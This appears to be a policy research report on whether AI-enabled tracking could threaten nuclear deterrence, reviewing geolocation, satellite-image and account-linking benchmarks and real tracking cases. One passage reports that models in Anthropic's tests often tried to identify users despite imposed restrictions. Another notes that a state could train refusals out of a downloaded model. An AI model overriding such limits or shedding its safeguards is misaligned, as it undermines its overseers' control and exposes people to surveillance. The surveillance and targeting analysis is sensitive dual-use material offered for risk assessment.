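
The equipment is the same in both cases, but in the crisis the leaders have good reason to believe the alarm. They also have less time to check it, because they think they could lose their missiles if they wait. In 1983 a Soviet warning system falsely reported an American attack. The officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. He might have judged differently if he had believed that American forces had just located every Soviet launcher.

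Geist and Lohn think that Russia has already moved in this direction. Around 2000, Russia expected to scrap its large silo-based missiles and protect its land-based force by putting missiles on vehicles. It later invested in a new silo-based missile, the Sarmat, which probably could not survive a first strike without active defences around its silo. Geist and Lohn infer that Russian leaders had lost confidence in their mobile launchers and now planned to fire during an attack. This fits the argument from fear well, but states also build large missiles for other reasons, such as carrying more warheads past missile defences.

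A state that fears for its leaders and communications may also delegate the authority to launch. The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter for this purpose. By most accounts, if the system detected a nuclear attack and got no response from the General Staff, it would pass launch authority to local commanders. Historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully deployed. Delegation makes retaliation more certain but lets more people start a nuclear war by mistake. Winter-Levy sees a similar trade-off in smaller precautions, such as driving mobile launchers faster or sending fewer radio messages that an enemy might intercept.

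In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) extends this reasoning to automation. He expects states that trust their second strike to keep AI away from the riskiest nuclear tasks, and states that doubt it to accept more danger. He suggests that North Korea and perhaps Pakistan might be more tempted to do so than the United States. Russia's Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that would carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean, is the clearest example so far. This is a prediction from theory, since Horowitz acknowledges that there is hardly any evidence yet about how militaries will use AI in their nuclear forces.

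Building more weapons is the slowest response and, in the short term, probably the safest. Additional launchers and decoys can restore a state's confidence, but they can also frighten its rival into building more. Geist and Lohn note that this can happen even when the technology that set off the race doesn't work, as with missile defence. CSIS suggests two measures that avoid this problem: interceptors with too short a range to protect anything but missile silos, and better protection for bombers. Either would help a force survive without weakening the other side's ability to retaliate against cities.

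Ukraine's raid on Russia's bombers is a partial test of how a state reacts when an enemy reaches its nuclear forces. Russia had long insisted that even a conventional attack on its strategic forces could provoke a nuclear response, but Ukraine attacked anyway, as Foreign Affairs' *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* recounts. CSIS cites estimates that the raid damaged or destroyed up to 70% of the bombers Russia could fly. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, which counts against the idea that any threat to nuclear forces leads quickly to escalation. The raid is much weaker evidence about a threat to the whole arsenal, because Russia's submarines and missiles were untouched and Ukraine had no nuclear weapons to follow up with.

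Lalwani and Winter-Levy's case against a disarming strike can calm these fears only if the frightened government believes it. They don't claim otherwise. Winter-Levy expects second-strike forces to survive, but he also expects protecting them to be expensive and to increase hostility and the risk of accidents. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI similarly predicts that if very advanced AI did threaten nuclear deterrence, countries would take risky steps to preserve it.

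### How China might read the trend

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. According to CSIS, Chinese strategists think they can keep this promise as long as enough of their forces would survive a full nuclear attack to retaliate. Better US tracking of those forces would therefore weaken the assumption behind the policy.

CSIS reports that Chinese strategists increasingly worry about American non-nuclear capabilities, and its modelling suggests they have reason to. CSIS expects no more than two or three silo-based missiles to survive an American strike in 2035, even if China filled all its new silos. In a crisis, China's noisy submarines would probably have to stay in protected waters from which their missiles cannot reach most of the United States. China would then depend on its mobile launchers, few of which survived in the same model. A Chinese planner who read this analysis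 would probably pay little attention to CSIS's conclusion that a disarming strike would still be very difficult.

According to CSIS, China's silos would strengthen its ability to retaliate if it could detect an attack and fire before the warheads arrived. This is also the posture that makes false alarms most dangerous. China has only three early-warning satellites in orbit, and CSIS does not think it has a mature system for launching under attack. A country that adopted this posture in a hurry, with an immature warning system, would run the same risk of launching on a false alarm that Petrov's superiors ran in 1983.

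This is suggestive evidence that fear of being found shapes a country's nuclear forces, but it does not isolate the effect of AI. Outside researchers discovered the silo fields in 2021, before general models could have made much difference. CSIS also says Chinese policy has several, often conflicting, drivers, and other experts explain the silos by a desire for status or even nuclear superiority. The Chinese military studies that The New York Times reviewed are more direct evidence that AI is now one of China's worries.

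China's suspicions also affect diplomacy. CSIS expects China to remain reluctant to negotiate until its arsenal is closer to the American one in both quality and numbers. If CSIS is right, each improvement in American tracking could delay talks that might make that tracking less frightening to China.

### Why a temporary lead may be especially dangerous

How fast the technology changes may matter more than the level it finally reaches. A government that expects to stay ahead for decades can wait, but one that expects its rival to catch up within two years has to decide whether to use its advantage while it lasts. The rival also has a reason to hurry, since it may be most exposed just before its new decoys or quieter submarines are ready.

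Winter-Levy compares how fast AI progress turns into a military advantage with how fast rivals adapt. When rivals adapt more slowly, a "window of vulnerability" opens. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* sets out two opposing views of how AI would affect such windows. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a rival's progress towards superintelligent AI could create opportunities for a disarming preventive strike. Edward Geist, the RAND researcher who wrote the 2018 report with Lohn, replies that AI may improve deception as much as detection and so become a "fog of war machine". If Geist is right, windows will be rarer, and leaders will find it harder to tell whether they are in one.

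The participants in the RAND workshops agreed that the riskiest time would come immediately after AI made something new possible, when errors and misunderstandings are most likely. Horowitz offers an explanation in which people at first trust a new technology more than it deserves. After some failures they trust it too little, even as it improves. Their expectations match its performance only once they have experience with it. He places the greatest danger to strategic stability in the early period of overconfidence, when militaries might take chances in a crisis because they overestimate how much AI has improved their surveillance.

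An immature tracking system could therefore do harm by leading both sides to react to a capability that neither had seen work. Its owner might trust it too much and act boldly, while the owner's rival, hearing the same exaggerated reports, might prepare to fire early. However, Horowitz's three stages are only a common pattern. He notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, improved steadily without a burst of hype.

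A state may find a short lead hard to exploit. Winter-Levy points out that governments take much longer to change their doctrine and bureaucracy than engineers take to make a breakthrough, so the lead could end before anyone was ready to use it. In his view, America's lead in tracking Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s was never good enough for a disarming strike. That lead ended without a war, but it lasted a long time by the standards of AI, and leaders had years to get used to it.

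The cheap countermeasures that make a disarming strike unlikely, such as nets and decoys, also help make an attacker's lead in tracking temporary. The attacker therefore has a reason to act before the defender deploys them. How worrying this is depends on whether the defender knows about the attacker's faster analysis. If it doesn't, it cannot respond in time, but it also has no new reason to panic.

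### How better observation could make war less likely

Governments can use the same satellites and software to reassure one another, and since New START expired they have had few other ways to do so. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal between the United States and Russia to do nothing drastic for six months, which would have run out in August. In September, *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) said that the Trump administration had failed to engage constructively with either Russia or China on nuclear weapons. The tone has since improved a little. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the leaders of all three countries agreed in Shenzhen in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, though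 this is still far short of a treaty with inspectors.

*Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes to fill part of the gap with "cooperative technical means", in which states would help one another check their forces from a distance. The Federation of American Scientists, which published the proposal, warned that losing New START's limits and information exchanges would increase mistrust and lead militaries to plan for the worst case. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) also treats avoiding worst-case thinking as a mark of good verification. If American planners can see that Russia has added 50 warheads, they don't have to prepare for the possibility that it has added 500.

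Verifying an arms limit requires a much less capable tracking system than an attack does. To check a limit of 100 launchers, a government needs a reasonably accurate count, which it can assemble over months from old images, and missing one launcher hardly matters. An attacker needs to know where all 100 are now. Modest improvements in image analysis could therefore help verification well before they made a disarming strike possible. A country could also park some launchers in the open at an agreed time so that a rival's satellites could count them, then hide them again.

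The two uses overlap. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, cited in a War on the Rocks article on verifying AI agreements, argue that arms control is so rare because access that lets a state check its rival's compliance can also reveal weaknesses to exploit in a war. Years of images collected to count launchers would also show where the launchers train and shelter. Silos are easier to include in an agreement because they are large and fixed, and their locations are already known.

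The satellites are also less secure than they were. Aerospace Corporation's *Noninterference with National Technical Means* warned that formal bans on interfering with the satellites and other remote sensors used for verification would lapse along with New START. A state that fears being found has a motive to jam or blind those satellites in a crisis. Doing so would hide its launchers, but it would also make it harder for its rival to confirm that no attack was under way.

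Better analysis could also make false alarms less frequent. NTI (2025), a nonprofit that works on nuclear security, says AI and other commercial technologies could increase confidence in warnings but also create new pathways to escalation. Horowitz adds that software that recognized a launch sooner could give leaders more time to think. In the warning-system example, making false alarms ten times rarer would also raise the chance that an alarm in the crisis was real from 91% to 99%, so an officer would have less reason to question the rare false one. Horowitz cites experiments in which people using a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one.

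Geist and Lohn describe an even better outcome, in which good intelligence makes surprise attacks harder to prepare, allies feel safer, and nuclear arsenals shrink. They say this would require rivals to have equivalent access to the technology, benign intentions, and justified confidence in its results. If only one side has the better system, the other will probably feel more vulnerable and suspicious. The United States is currently ahead in both sensors and AI, so better tracking seems more likely to frighten China than to reassure it.

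### What this implies for testing

A model that gives no real uplift in tracking could still be dangerous if a rival believed that it did and feared that its own forces would be found. Testers could concentrate on real uplift if the only danger were that a state might be tempted to strike, but no test of the model can measure what a rival believes. Governments would have to look for evidence of that belief in what foreign militaries write and how they move their forces.

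Tests can still provide information relevant to perceptions, and the most useful addition would be to measure how often a model is confidently wrong. Two models that each find eight launchers out of ten would get the same score on a single accuracy measure, even if one marks the remaining two as unknown and the other invents positions for them. The first gives its user a reason to hold back, while the second could persuade a leader that a strike would work.

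The danger of temporary leads is a reason to repeat the tests with each new generation of models and watch for sudden jumps. If an improvement arrives in one release rather than gradually, other states might not have time to disperse their launchers or build decoys.

Testing could also help correct exaggerated beliefs, since Horowitz's remedy for overconfidence is knowledge of what a system can and cannot do. It would help first at home, where officials may be hearing inflated claims from software vendors. Persuading a rival would be much harder, and publishing results could itself cause alarm. An American company's finding that its public model cannot track mobile launchers would do little to reassure Beijing about what the US military can do with a classified one.

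## Controlled tests of general models on locating people and places

In the published tests closest to strategic target-tracking, a general model has to work out where a photo was taken, where a person lives, or what a satellite image shows. In September 2026, Anthropic compared how well several Claude models and open-weight Chinese models could locate photos and people. The company had a practical reason to run these tests, since its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists surveillance among seven kinds of misuse that Anthropic had recently disrupted. Academic researchers have also tested general models on locating photos and on interpreting satellite images.

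### Locating photographs

Anthropic's photo test used 6,000 pictures with precise location tags from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The company hid the tags from the models, removed images that nobody could place, such as drawings and extreme close-ups, and stratified the rest by continent. The models had no web search or other tools, so they had to guess each location from the picture and what they had learned in training. The error for each guess was its distance from the tagged location.

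Anthropic had no human results for these photos, so it used results from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Google Street View scene. These results come from 458 duels that Haas and colleagues analysed in 2024.

| Model or group of players | Median error | Guesses within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
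| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01% of players) | 151 km | Not given |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (Chinese, downloadable) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | Not given |

Public Flickr photos may have been in the models' training data, so Anthropic also tested photos from after the training cutoff. The results had a similar spread, so memorization probably does not explain the scores. Anthropic concluded that the best models are approaching superhuman ability to identify where outdoor photos were taken.

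The comparison behind that conclusion is loose, and it isn't obvious which side it favours. The players saw roadside scenes, while Anthropic's models saw whatever Flickr users chose to photograph, which probably included more landmarks. But the players could turn and move around, while the models had only one picture per location. That freedom helps a lot. *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) found that the median error of Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash fell from 118.5 km with four fixed views to 5 km when it could explore the scene.

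*GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) made a more direct comparison by testing both players and models on scenes from GeoGuessr. Three expert players, including the 2025 world champion, named the right country 90% to 97% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was right 91% of the time. Talreja and colleagues concluded that humans were still slightly ahead. However, all three players co-wrote the paper, and the models are older than the ones Anthropic tested. Together, the two studies are good evidence that the best models are about as good as the best players, and weaker evidence that they are better. An intelligence agency can hire experts, so its main gain from the models would be in the number of photos it could process.

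A median error of 37 km is excellent in a game but of little use for aiming a weapon. A circle of that radius covers about 4,300 square kilometres, more than the 2,800 square kilometres that a launcher could reach in 45 minutes in the earlier example, and half of the guesses are off by more than 37 km.

The share of guesses within 1 km matters more for targeting than the median error, and it differs much less between models. Opus 5's median error was almost five times Mythos Preview's, but it placed 18.0% of photos within 1 km, compared with 23.7% for Mythos Preview. Much of the progress between them therefore seems to come from avoiding wildly wrong guesses. In one example, Mythos 5 correctly located a pub in Cape Town, while Sonnet 5 placed it in Wellington because a more famous pub with the same name is in New Zealand.

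Exact hits may also be increasing slowly. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (Grainge, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models. The best, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, placed 19.1% of 3,000 Flickr photos within 1 km. Anthropic's figure a year later was 23.7%, but the comparison is only rough because the photos were different. One possible reason for the slow increase is that many photos don't contain enough information to identify the spot.

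The type of photo affects the score more than the choice of model. GPT-4.1 placed 61% of pictures resembling social-media posts within 1 km of their true location. About half of those pictures came from the United States, and about 85% contained text. On 500 street scenes from around the world, including rural areas, it got within 100 km only 11.6% of the time. Newer models would surely do better, but the places where missile launchers operate probably look more like the rural scenes than the social-media pictures.

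The 5 km median error in *GeoAgent* also depends on the choice of places. Mukherjee and colleagues took every scene from within two miles of a city's centre, so a model that recognized the city was already within a few kilometres. Gemini named the right city about half the time. Six volunteers with beginner or intermediate GeoGuessr experience named it 7% of the time, with a median error of 996 km. The models did worse in developing regions than in developed ones.

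Tests built on Street View are also limited to places where Google has collected images. Google has almost none from mainland China, a gap that matters for evaluating strategic target-tracking.

### Large misses and altered photos

The median error doesn't reflect how bad the worst guesses are. If a model is off by 5 km on 90 photos and by 5,000 km on another 10, its median error is 5 km, but its mean error is about 505 km.

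Real results are similar. In *Not Where You Think* (2026), a method built on Gemini 3 Flash had a median error of 9 km and a mean error of 521 km. With GPT-5 mini, the same method had a median of 29 km and a mean of 1,321 km. In *ERGeoBench* (2026), every model tested had a large gap between mean and median error, and guesses on the far side of the world were common.

A terrible guess loses one round in a game, but a state planning to destroy every launcher could tolerate few such guesses. It would therefore need to know which of the model's answers to trust. Anthropic's published results do not include a measure of this.

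Talreja and colleagues tested how well an analyst could judge a model's answer by the evidence it gives, by comparing the models' explanations with those of the expert players. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how closely explanations matched, the experts scored about 57 against one another, and the best model scored about 44 against the experts. Small open models scored between 22 and 29. A program that was given the location but not the picture, and invented its evidence, scored 18.

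The models tended to jump to a conclusion and then justify it, sometimes with details that weren't in the picture. A model can produce a convincing explanation for a wrong answer, so these explanations are least helpful when an analyst needs them to catch a mistake.

There is some evidence that someone determined to hide can mislead general models. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) describes a tool that alters photos to protect the poster's privacy. The tool raised GPT-5's median location error from about 2 km to 56 km and Claude Opus 4.5's from about 3 km to 39 km, though the test apparently covered only a handful of cases.

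The photo tests tell us little about military deception. The privacy tool works because the person hiding controls the photo. A launcher's crew cannot edit an enemy's satellite images, so it has to change what the satellite photographs, using nets, decoys or disguises, and the tests included none of these.

### Locating people from their posts

Anthropic also tested how well models could work out where people live from a week of their posts. It used GeoText, a public collection of geotagged Twitter posts from 2010. Anthropic defined a user's home as the centre of the small cluster of points where they had posted most. After it removed users without a clear home, 1,697 remained. The models could use a restricted search tool.

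Mythos Preview had the lowest median error, at 20.1 km, followed by Mythos 5 at 20.9 km and Opus 5 at 21.7 km. Kimi K3 came next at 26.4 km. The median error was 31.0 km for GLM 5.2, another downloadable Chinese model, and 31.3 km for Sonnet 5. Always guessing New York, where many of the users lived, gave a median error of 727 km.

These scores are much closer together than the photo scores. Anthropic infers that the abilities involved are now common across models. If so, a developer that withheld its best model would keep very little of this capability from the public, because anyone can download a model that does nearly as well.

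GeoText had been public for 16 years, so the models might have seen it in training. To check, Anthropic gave each model the pseudonyms of 185 users without any of their posts. A model that had memorized the collection could have located those users, but none did better than always guessing New York. Anthropic's software also blocked searches that contained a pseudonym or a passage copied from a post, and the search records showed no attempt to find the collection. These checks are fairly convincing evidence that the models inferred users' locations from what they wrote.

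At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, or 8%, within 1 km of home. This overstates what any single model did, because someone using all six would not know in advance which one was right. Anthropic also examined how the models had succeeded:

| Why a model got within 1 km | Users | Share of the 135 |
|---|---|---|
| The user mentioned a specific place | 95 | 70% |
| The user's language and interests pointed to the area | 17 | 13% |
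| Probably a lucky guess | 23 | 17% |

Most of the exact results therefore came from people who had more or less said where they were. Only 17 of 1,697 users, or 1%, revealed their location less directly. This share matters for military targets because a force that is trying to hide can order its members not to name places, but it is much harder to stop them from giving clues through how they write.

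The 1% may underestimate what models can do. Anthropic suspects that its restrictions on searching and on identifying users held the models back, and that a more persistent investigation would locate people more accurately. It wants to be cautious about whether and how to test this. The models often tried to identify users despite the restrictions. In one case, two models worked out the right metropolitan area from a clue about a user's family, but their guesses were still 87 to 95 km from the user's home.

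The test is closer to surveillance than to finding launchers. A soldier's home stays in one place for years, and the model had a week of posts about the same person. Even a perfect result would reveal only where the soldier lives. The other side's intelligence service probably already knows about any large missile base nearby, and the soldier's address wouldn't show where a launcher went after leaving it.

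### Linking accounts to the same person

Anthropic's third test asked models to work out which accounts on different platforms belonged to the same person and then sort the people by how relevant they were to an investigation. Anthropic had a model write the posts from fictional protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. Of the 200 tasks, 68 were easy, 68 medium and 64 hard. The harder ones had less evidence connecting the accounts.

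Anthropic scored both parts of the test with a measure called F1, which combines two rates. Precision is the share of the model's claimed links that are real. Recall is the share of the real links that it finds. With precision *P* and recall *R*,

F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

A model that found 60% of the real links and was right about 90% of those it reported would score 72%. A model cannot score well by reporting links everywhere or reporting only its most confident one.

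Mythos Preview did best on both parts of the test. Kimi K3 matched Mythos 5 and Opus 5 at sorting people. It linked accounts about as well as the leading models on the easy and medium tasks but fell behind on the hard ones, which had more noise and people who took more care to hide. This is slight evidence that careful behaviour still protects people against weaker models, but Anthropic changed the noise and the care together, so the result can't show how much each mattered.

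The main weakness is that the posts are invented. Anthropic says they contain repetitive, artificial phrasing, and it uses the scores to compare models, not to predict how well any of them would do on real accounts. The repetition could make linking easier than in reality if one fictional person keeps using the same odd phrase, or harder if all the fictional people share it.

The speed is more likely to carry over to real intelligence work, because it depends less on whether the posts are realistic. Mythos Preview took 11 minutes, about a fourteenth of the time a person would need just to read the material. If agencies have more data than they can examine, as Winter-Levy suspects, a model could help by examining the rest, even if it made as many mistakes as a junior analyst.

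For nuclear forces, the most plausible use would be identifying the people who work with them. Both the Wringer debriefings and Israel's campaign against Iran depended on people with access to the target. Knowing which accounts belong to a missile force's engineers could help a state decide whom to watch, but the state would still need one of them to reveal something about where the weapons go.

### What general models see in satellite images

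Satellite images are much closer to the evidence a state would use to look for launchers. *RRS-10K* (Lai, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used 10,738 satellite pictures of military sites in 24 countries to test 43 models that handle both images and text. The pictures show airports, ports, barracks, radar facilities, training grounds and launch sites. Several of the researchers work at China's National University of Defense Technology, so the benchmark also shows that Chinese military researchers are interested in this ability.

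Gemini 3 Flash had the highest average score, 71.4%. Qwen3-VL-235B, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, was close behind at 69.6%. Most questions were multiple-choice with four options, so random guessing would score about 25% on those. Gemini identified the specific type of site 88% of the time.

The models did much worse when they had to mark where a described object was in the picture. GPT-5.4 led with 49.9%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 25.8%, and most of the open models scored close to zero. Gemini led overall but scored exactly zero on this task, which may have more to do with how it writes coordinates than with what it can see. GPT-5.4's lead is also a little suspect, because Lai and colleagues used the same model to write the object descriptions, which human reviewers then corrected. No model counted objects correctly more than about 64% of the time.

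This pattern is the opposite of what a hunt for launchers requires. A state usually already knows which sites are missile bases. It needs to know how many launchers are at a base today and exactly where they are, and the models had difficulty with both.

The benchmark also includes only pictures of military sites, so a model never has to search through thousands of images of fields and car parks to find one. This leaves out the false alarms that make rare targets so hard to find in the million-vehicle example.

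Lai and colleagues tested the models on poor images by adding random noise and covering random parts of the picture. Gemini still answered 83% of the questions correctly when part of the image was covered. Camouflage is a harder test, because a crew covers the parts of a launcher that would identify it, while a random patch usually covers something less important.

General models have had even more trouble with radar images, which matter because radar works at night and through cloud. In *SARLANG-1M* (2025), one general model described a radar image of storage tanks as bright lights in a night scene. Another took the tanks for grid-like streets, and a third described them only as a grid-patterned area. Models did better after training on radar images. All of these were small models from 2023 and 2024, so their mistakes are poor evidence about today's best models. But MacDonald's study of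 launcher tracking was about radar satellites, and a good score on holiday photos doesn't show that a model can read radar images.

### General models and specialised detectors

A state can train software specifically to find launchers, so the value of a general model depends on whether it does better than that software, which varies with the task.

General models are better than specialized programs at locating ordinary photos, where broad knowledge of the world helps. In *Learning to Wander* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and other leading general models beat GeoCLIP, a program built to locate photos, at identifying both streets and cities.

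Specialised software is better than general models at picking out objects. *LMM-Det* (2025) reports that conventional detectors still outperformed a multimodal model on ordinary photos, even when that model had a specialist detector built in. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five detectors that can search for anything a user names, none of which had trained on aerial images. The best found 25% of the objects in 3,592 pictures, and 69% of its detections were false. These detectors are not chat models, and some are several years old, but they show that software trained mainly on ground-level images can do very badly on aerial ones.

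The most relevant comparison for military sites is small. In *MilChat*, Köksal and Alatan (2025) trained a small language model on about 300 satellite images, then tested it on 203 pictures of fixed air-defence sites and 100 civilian scenes. It recognized 80.8% of the air-defence sites. Six general models from OpenAI and Anthropic, all from early 2025 or before, recognized between 13% and 33%.

The gap is real but exaggerated. Köksal and Alatan deliberately made the test hard: 188 of the 203 military pictures were ones that another large general model had failed to recognize. They also asked for an open description of each picture and counted a success only if the model used a military term, so a model could fail just by not mentioning the military purpose. When they asked the large model directly whether each of the 318 pictures in their full collection showed a military area, it recognized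 245, compared with 101 when they asked for a description. They did not report how many civilian scenes it would label military if asked the same question, so the higher number may partly reflect a greater tendency to say yes.

The specialised model wrongly flagged two of the 100 civilian scenes. At that rate, most of the sites it flagged in a search of a whole country would still be false alarms. It also missed sites because of camouflage, vegetation and poor resolution, even though these sites, unlike launchers, don't move.

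Training on a broad range of satellite images isn't enough to make a model better than a general-purpose one. Two models that other researchers had adapted for satellite images recognized none of the 203 military sites. *Landsat30-AU* (2025), a test using satellite images of Australia, also found serious weaknesses in specialised models, one of which scored lowest of any model on basic object recognition. Vanyan, Barseghyan and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Satellite Tasks Need Special Pretraining?* that, at small scale, training on satellite images brought no consistent improvement over general-purpose vision models. Training on the particular kind of target did help in Köksal and Alatan's study.

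A nuclear-armed state that has photographed a rival's launchers for decades can train a detector on those images, and that detector would probably spot launchers better than a chat model. A general model would then be more useful for explaining unusual detections, comparing them with written reports, or helping engineers improve the detector.

Köksal and Alatan started with a small general model that recognized 19% of the sites, and training it on a few hundred pictures raised that to 81%. A pre-release test of the original model alone would therefore have understated how well it could recognize the sites after a user with the weights trained it.

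### Moving targets and opponents who adapt

Following a target requires a model to connect observations over time, and far fewer tests measure this than measure performance on single images. Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) note in *Geospatial-Temporal Sensemaking of Remote Sensing Activity Detections with Multimodal Large Language Model* that most research combining language models with satellite images describes one picture, or the difference between two. To begin to address this, they have published 21,837 images of building sites and a training method, but no scores.

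A building site is also much easier to track than a mobile launcher. It stays in the same place and changes over months or years, so a missed image hardly matters, whereas a launcher can be kilometres away within minutes. A model that could follow construction perfectly might help a state notice new silos or tunnels, but this ability would be only weak evidence that it could keep track of one vehicle among thousands after a gap in coverage.

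*GeoAgent* comes closest to testing whether models revise a wrong answer. Mukherjee and colleagues let models collect more evidence as they moved through a scene, and found that a model whose first guess was wrong often failed to correct it. Accuracy stopped improving after about five steps. Removing the eight-step limit brought no meaningful gain and tended to make models stick more firmly to their first guess. A state that uses decoys wants its enemy to make an early mistake that further searching does not correct. The test scenes were not designed to mislead, so models would probably perform worse against a real opponent.

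These tests provide no evidence about finding submarines at sea. The models worked with photos, posts, and optical or radar images, which contain no trace of a quiet submarine hundreds of metres down. A photo or post might reveal that a submarine had left port, but finding it would then depend on sonar, and the published tests include no underwater sound.

Tests of whether a model agrees to help are also easy to confuse with tests of whether it can. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 mentions a "tracking and surveillance suite" among its checks on how the model responds to requests that may break the company's rules. A good result means Sonnet 5 handles such requests appropriately, but the suite doesn't measure how accurately the model could locate somebody if it complied. A state running a downloaded model could also train its refusals away.

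## Cases of military forces tracked with public data and AI

Benchmarks don't show whether anyone can use such tools against real forces, whose commanders try to keep them hidden. Several recent cases provide partial evidence. In the earliest of these, people learned a good deal about nuclear forces without using a general model, and their findings are the baseline for judging what newer models add.

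### Finds that needed no general model

In June 2021, The Washington Post reported that Jeffrey Lewis and Decker Eveleth, of the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had found about 120 missile silos under construction near Yumen, in north-western China. They used pictures from Planet Labs, an American company whose satellites photograph much of the Earth every day. A month later, Matt Korda and Hans Kristensen of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field, of about 110 silos, near Hami. The US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute described a third field in August.

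People found these fields by looking at photographs. The silos stood in regular grids in open desert, and the covers over many of the excavations hid the work inside but made the sites easier to recognise. A field takes a year or more to build, so a picture several weeks old was nearly as useful as a new one.

The news probably surprised the public much more than American intelligence. US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, responded that the public was discovering what the command had been saying all along. The research may therefore have given the US government close to zero uplift. The photographs also showed silos being built but not missiles being loaded, so they could not show which silos hold missiles.

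An earlier study, *Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites using deep convolutional neural networks* (2017), measured how much time a specialised program could save in this kind of search. Marcum, Davis and colleagues at the University of Missouri trained a program to recognise air-defence sites in satellite images and applied it to about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China. The program picked out likely sites and human analysts checked them. This took about 42 minutes, while people searching a comparable area by eye needed about 60 hours. Both methods were about 90% accurate.

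The study compared people with and without the tool, which almost none of the later cases do. It is good evidence that a lack of labour can slow a search more than a lack of data. But the air-defence sites were stationary and had a distinctive layout, and the images had already been collected when timing began. A missile launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour could cover 28 kilometres in those 42 minutes. The program was also a narrow detector built nearly a decade ago. Any state with good satellite images could have had something similar since then, so a general model has to beat that kind of detector rather than the 60-hour search without the tool.

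In January 2025, the French newspaper Le Monde came closer to tracking a survivable force. Its journalists examined public records on Strava, an app for logging runs and bicycle rides. They found more than 450 users who had exercised at Île Longue, the Brittany base of France's four missile submarines. Gaps in some crew members' records let the journalists infer when submarines had left on patrol and returned. The French navy acknowledged carelessness but denied that it endangered the base's work.

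This was pattern-of-life analysis against missile submarines, and it worked without AI. But it produced dates, which are of very little help in locating a submarine. A boat that has sailed for ten days at an average of 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 2,400 kilometres of port, an area of about 18 million square kilometres, some of it land. The dates would be more useful to an enemy submarine already waiting near the base to follow a boat out, as American submarines followed Soviet ones. They might also show how many boats were at sea in a given month.

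A general model could analyze fitness-app data in the same way for many more people and bases than a newspaper has time to cover. Whether that matters depends on sailors continuing to use the apps. A navy can enforce a rule against them in a few weeks, and doing so costs far less than building a quieter submarine.

### What MizarVision published

In the days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the Chinese company MizarVision posted satellite images of American forces gathering for the attack, in which AI had identified aircraft and equipment. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the company's X account made its first post on 24 February.

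| What the images showed | Date posted | Did the target move? |
|---|---|---|
| The aircraft carrier Gerald R. Ford, with aircraft on its deck | 26 February | Yes |
| The carrier Abraham Lincoln, apparently meeting a supply ship off Oman | 26 February | Yes |
| Eleven F-22 fighters at Ovda air base in Israel | 27 February | Parked or on the runway |
| Patriot air-defence batteries around al-Udeid air base in Qatar | 28 February | Movable, but in position |

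MizarVision owns no satellites. It analyses images taken by others and does not disclose whose they are. A group of Chinese scholars and former officers said most came from American and European companies. Planet and Vantor, the two main American suppliers, deny selling to MizarVision. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Chinese firms market Iran war intelligence ‘exposing’ U.S. forces*, Planet also checked the images posted during the war and found that none were its own. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, believes MizarVision buys many of its images from China's Jilin satellites.

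AI scanned the images and labeled what was in them, work that FlightGlobal says once needed many skilled analysts. This is consistent with the Missouri result. A detector trained on military equipment could do this work, so the images are not evidence that a general model was involved. They also don't show how often the software mislabels objects, because the company chose which images to post.

The carriers are the most interesting cases because they moved. MizarVision said that satellites had "continuously tracked" the Ford after it left a naval base in Crete. But a carrier is an enormous surface ship, and it sails with escorts from a port that anyone can watch. In another post, the company followed an American patrol aircraft to part of the Arabian Sea and suggested that it was protecting the Lincoln. This was a sensible interpretation, but observers already knew that the Lincoln was operating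 there.

The company may be overstating its abilities. Its website claims that it tracked the American build-up months before the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Analysts told the Inquirer that the operation caught Beijing off guard, which casts doubt on that claim. A second Chinese firm, Jing'an Technology, released what it said was a recording of communications between two American stealth bombers, then deleted it. US officials doubted that Chinese firms could intercept such communications. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, suspected that Chinese intelligence was under pressure after the Maduro operation and wanted these companies to show how much they could see.

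### What US officials concluded about Iran's targeting

The public evidence that Iran used MizarVision's images to choose targets is much weaker than the evidence for the images themselves. In April, the Australian broadcaster ABC News quoted one unnamed source in the US Defense Intelligence Agency, who said the Pentagon believed that Iran's Revolutionary Guards were using the images this way. A more cautious ABC follow-up said that the agency had assessed the tool as a threat and that the images "could" help Iran. Army Recognition's *Iran Uses Chinese AI Satellite Imagery to Target U.S. Military Bases* (2026) then attributed the claim to "officials", in the plural, and left out the doubt. All three reports rely on the same source, though a reader might mistake them for three sources that agree.

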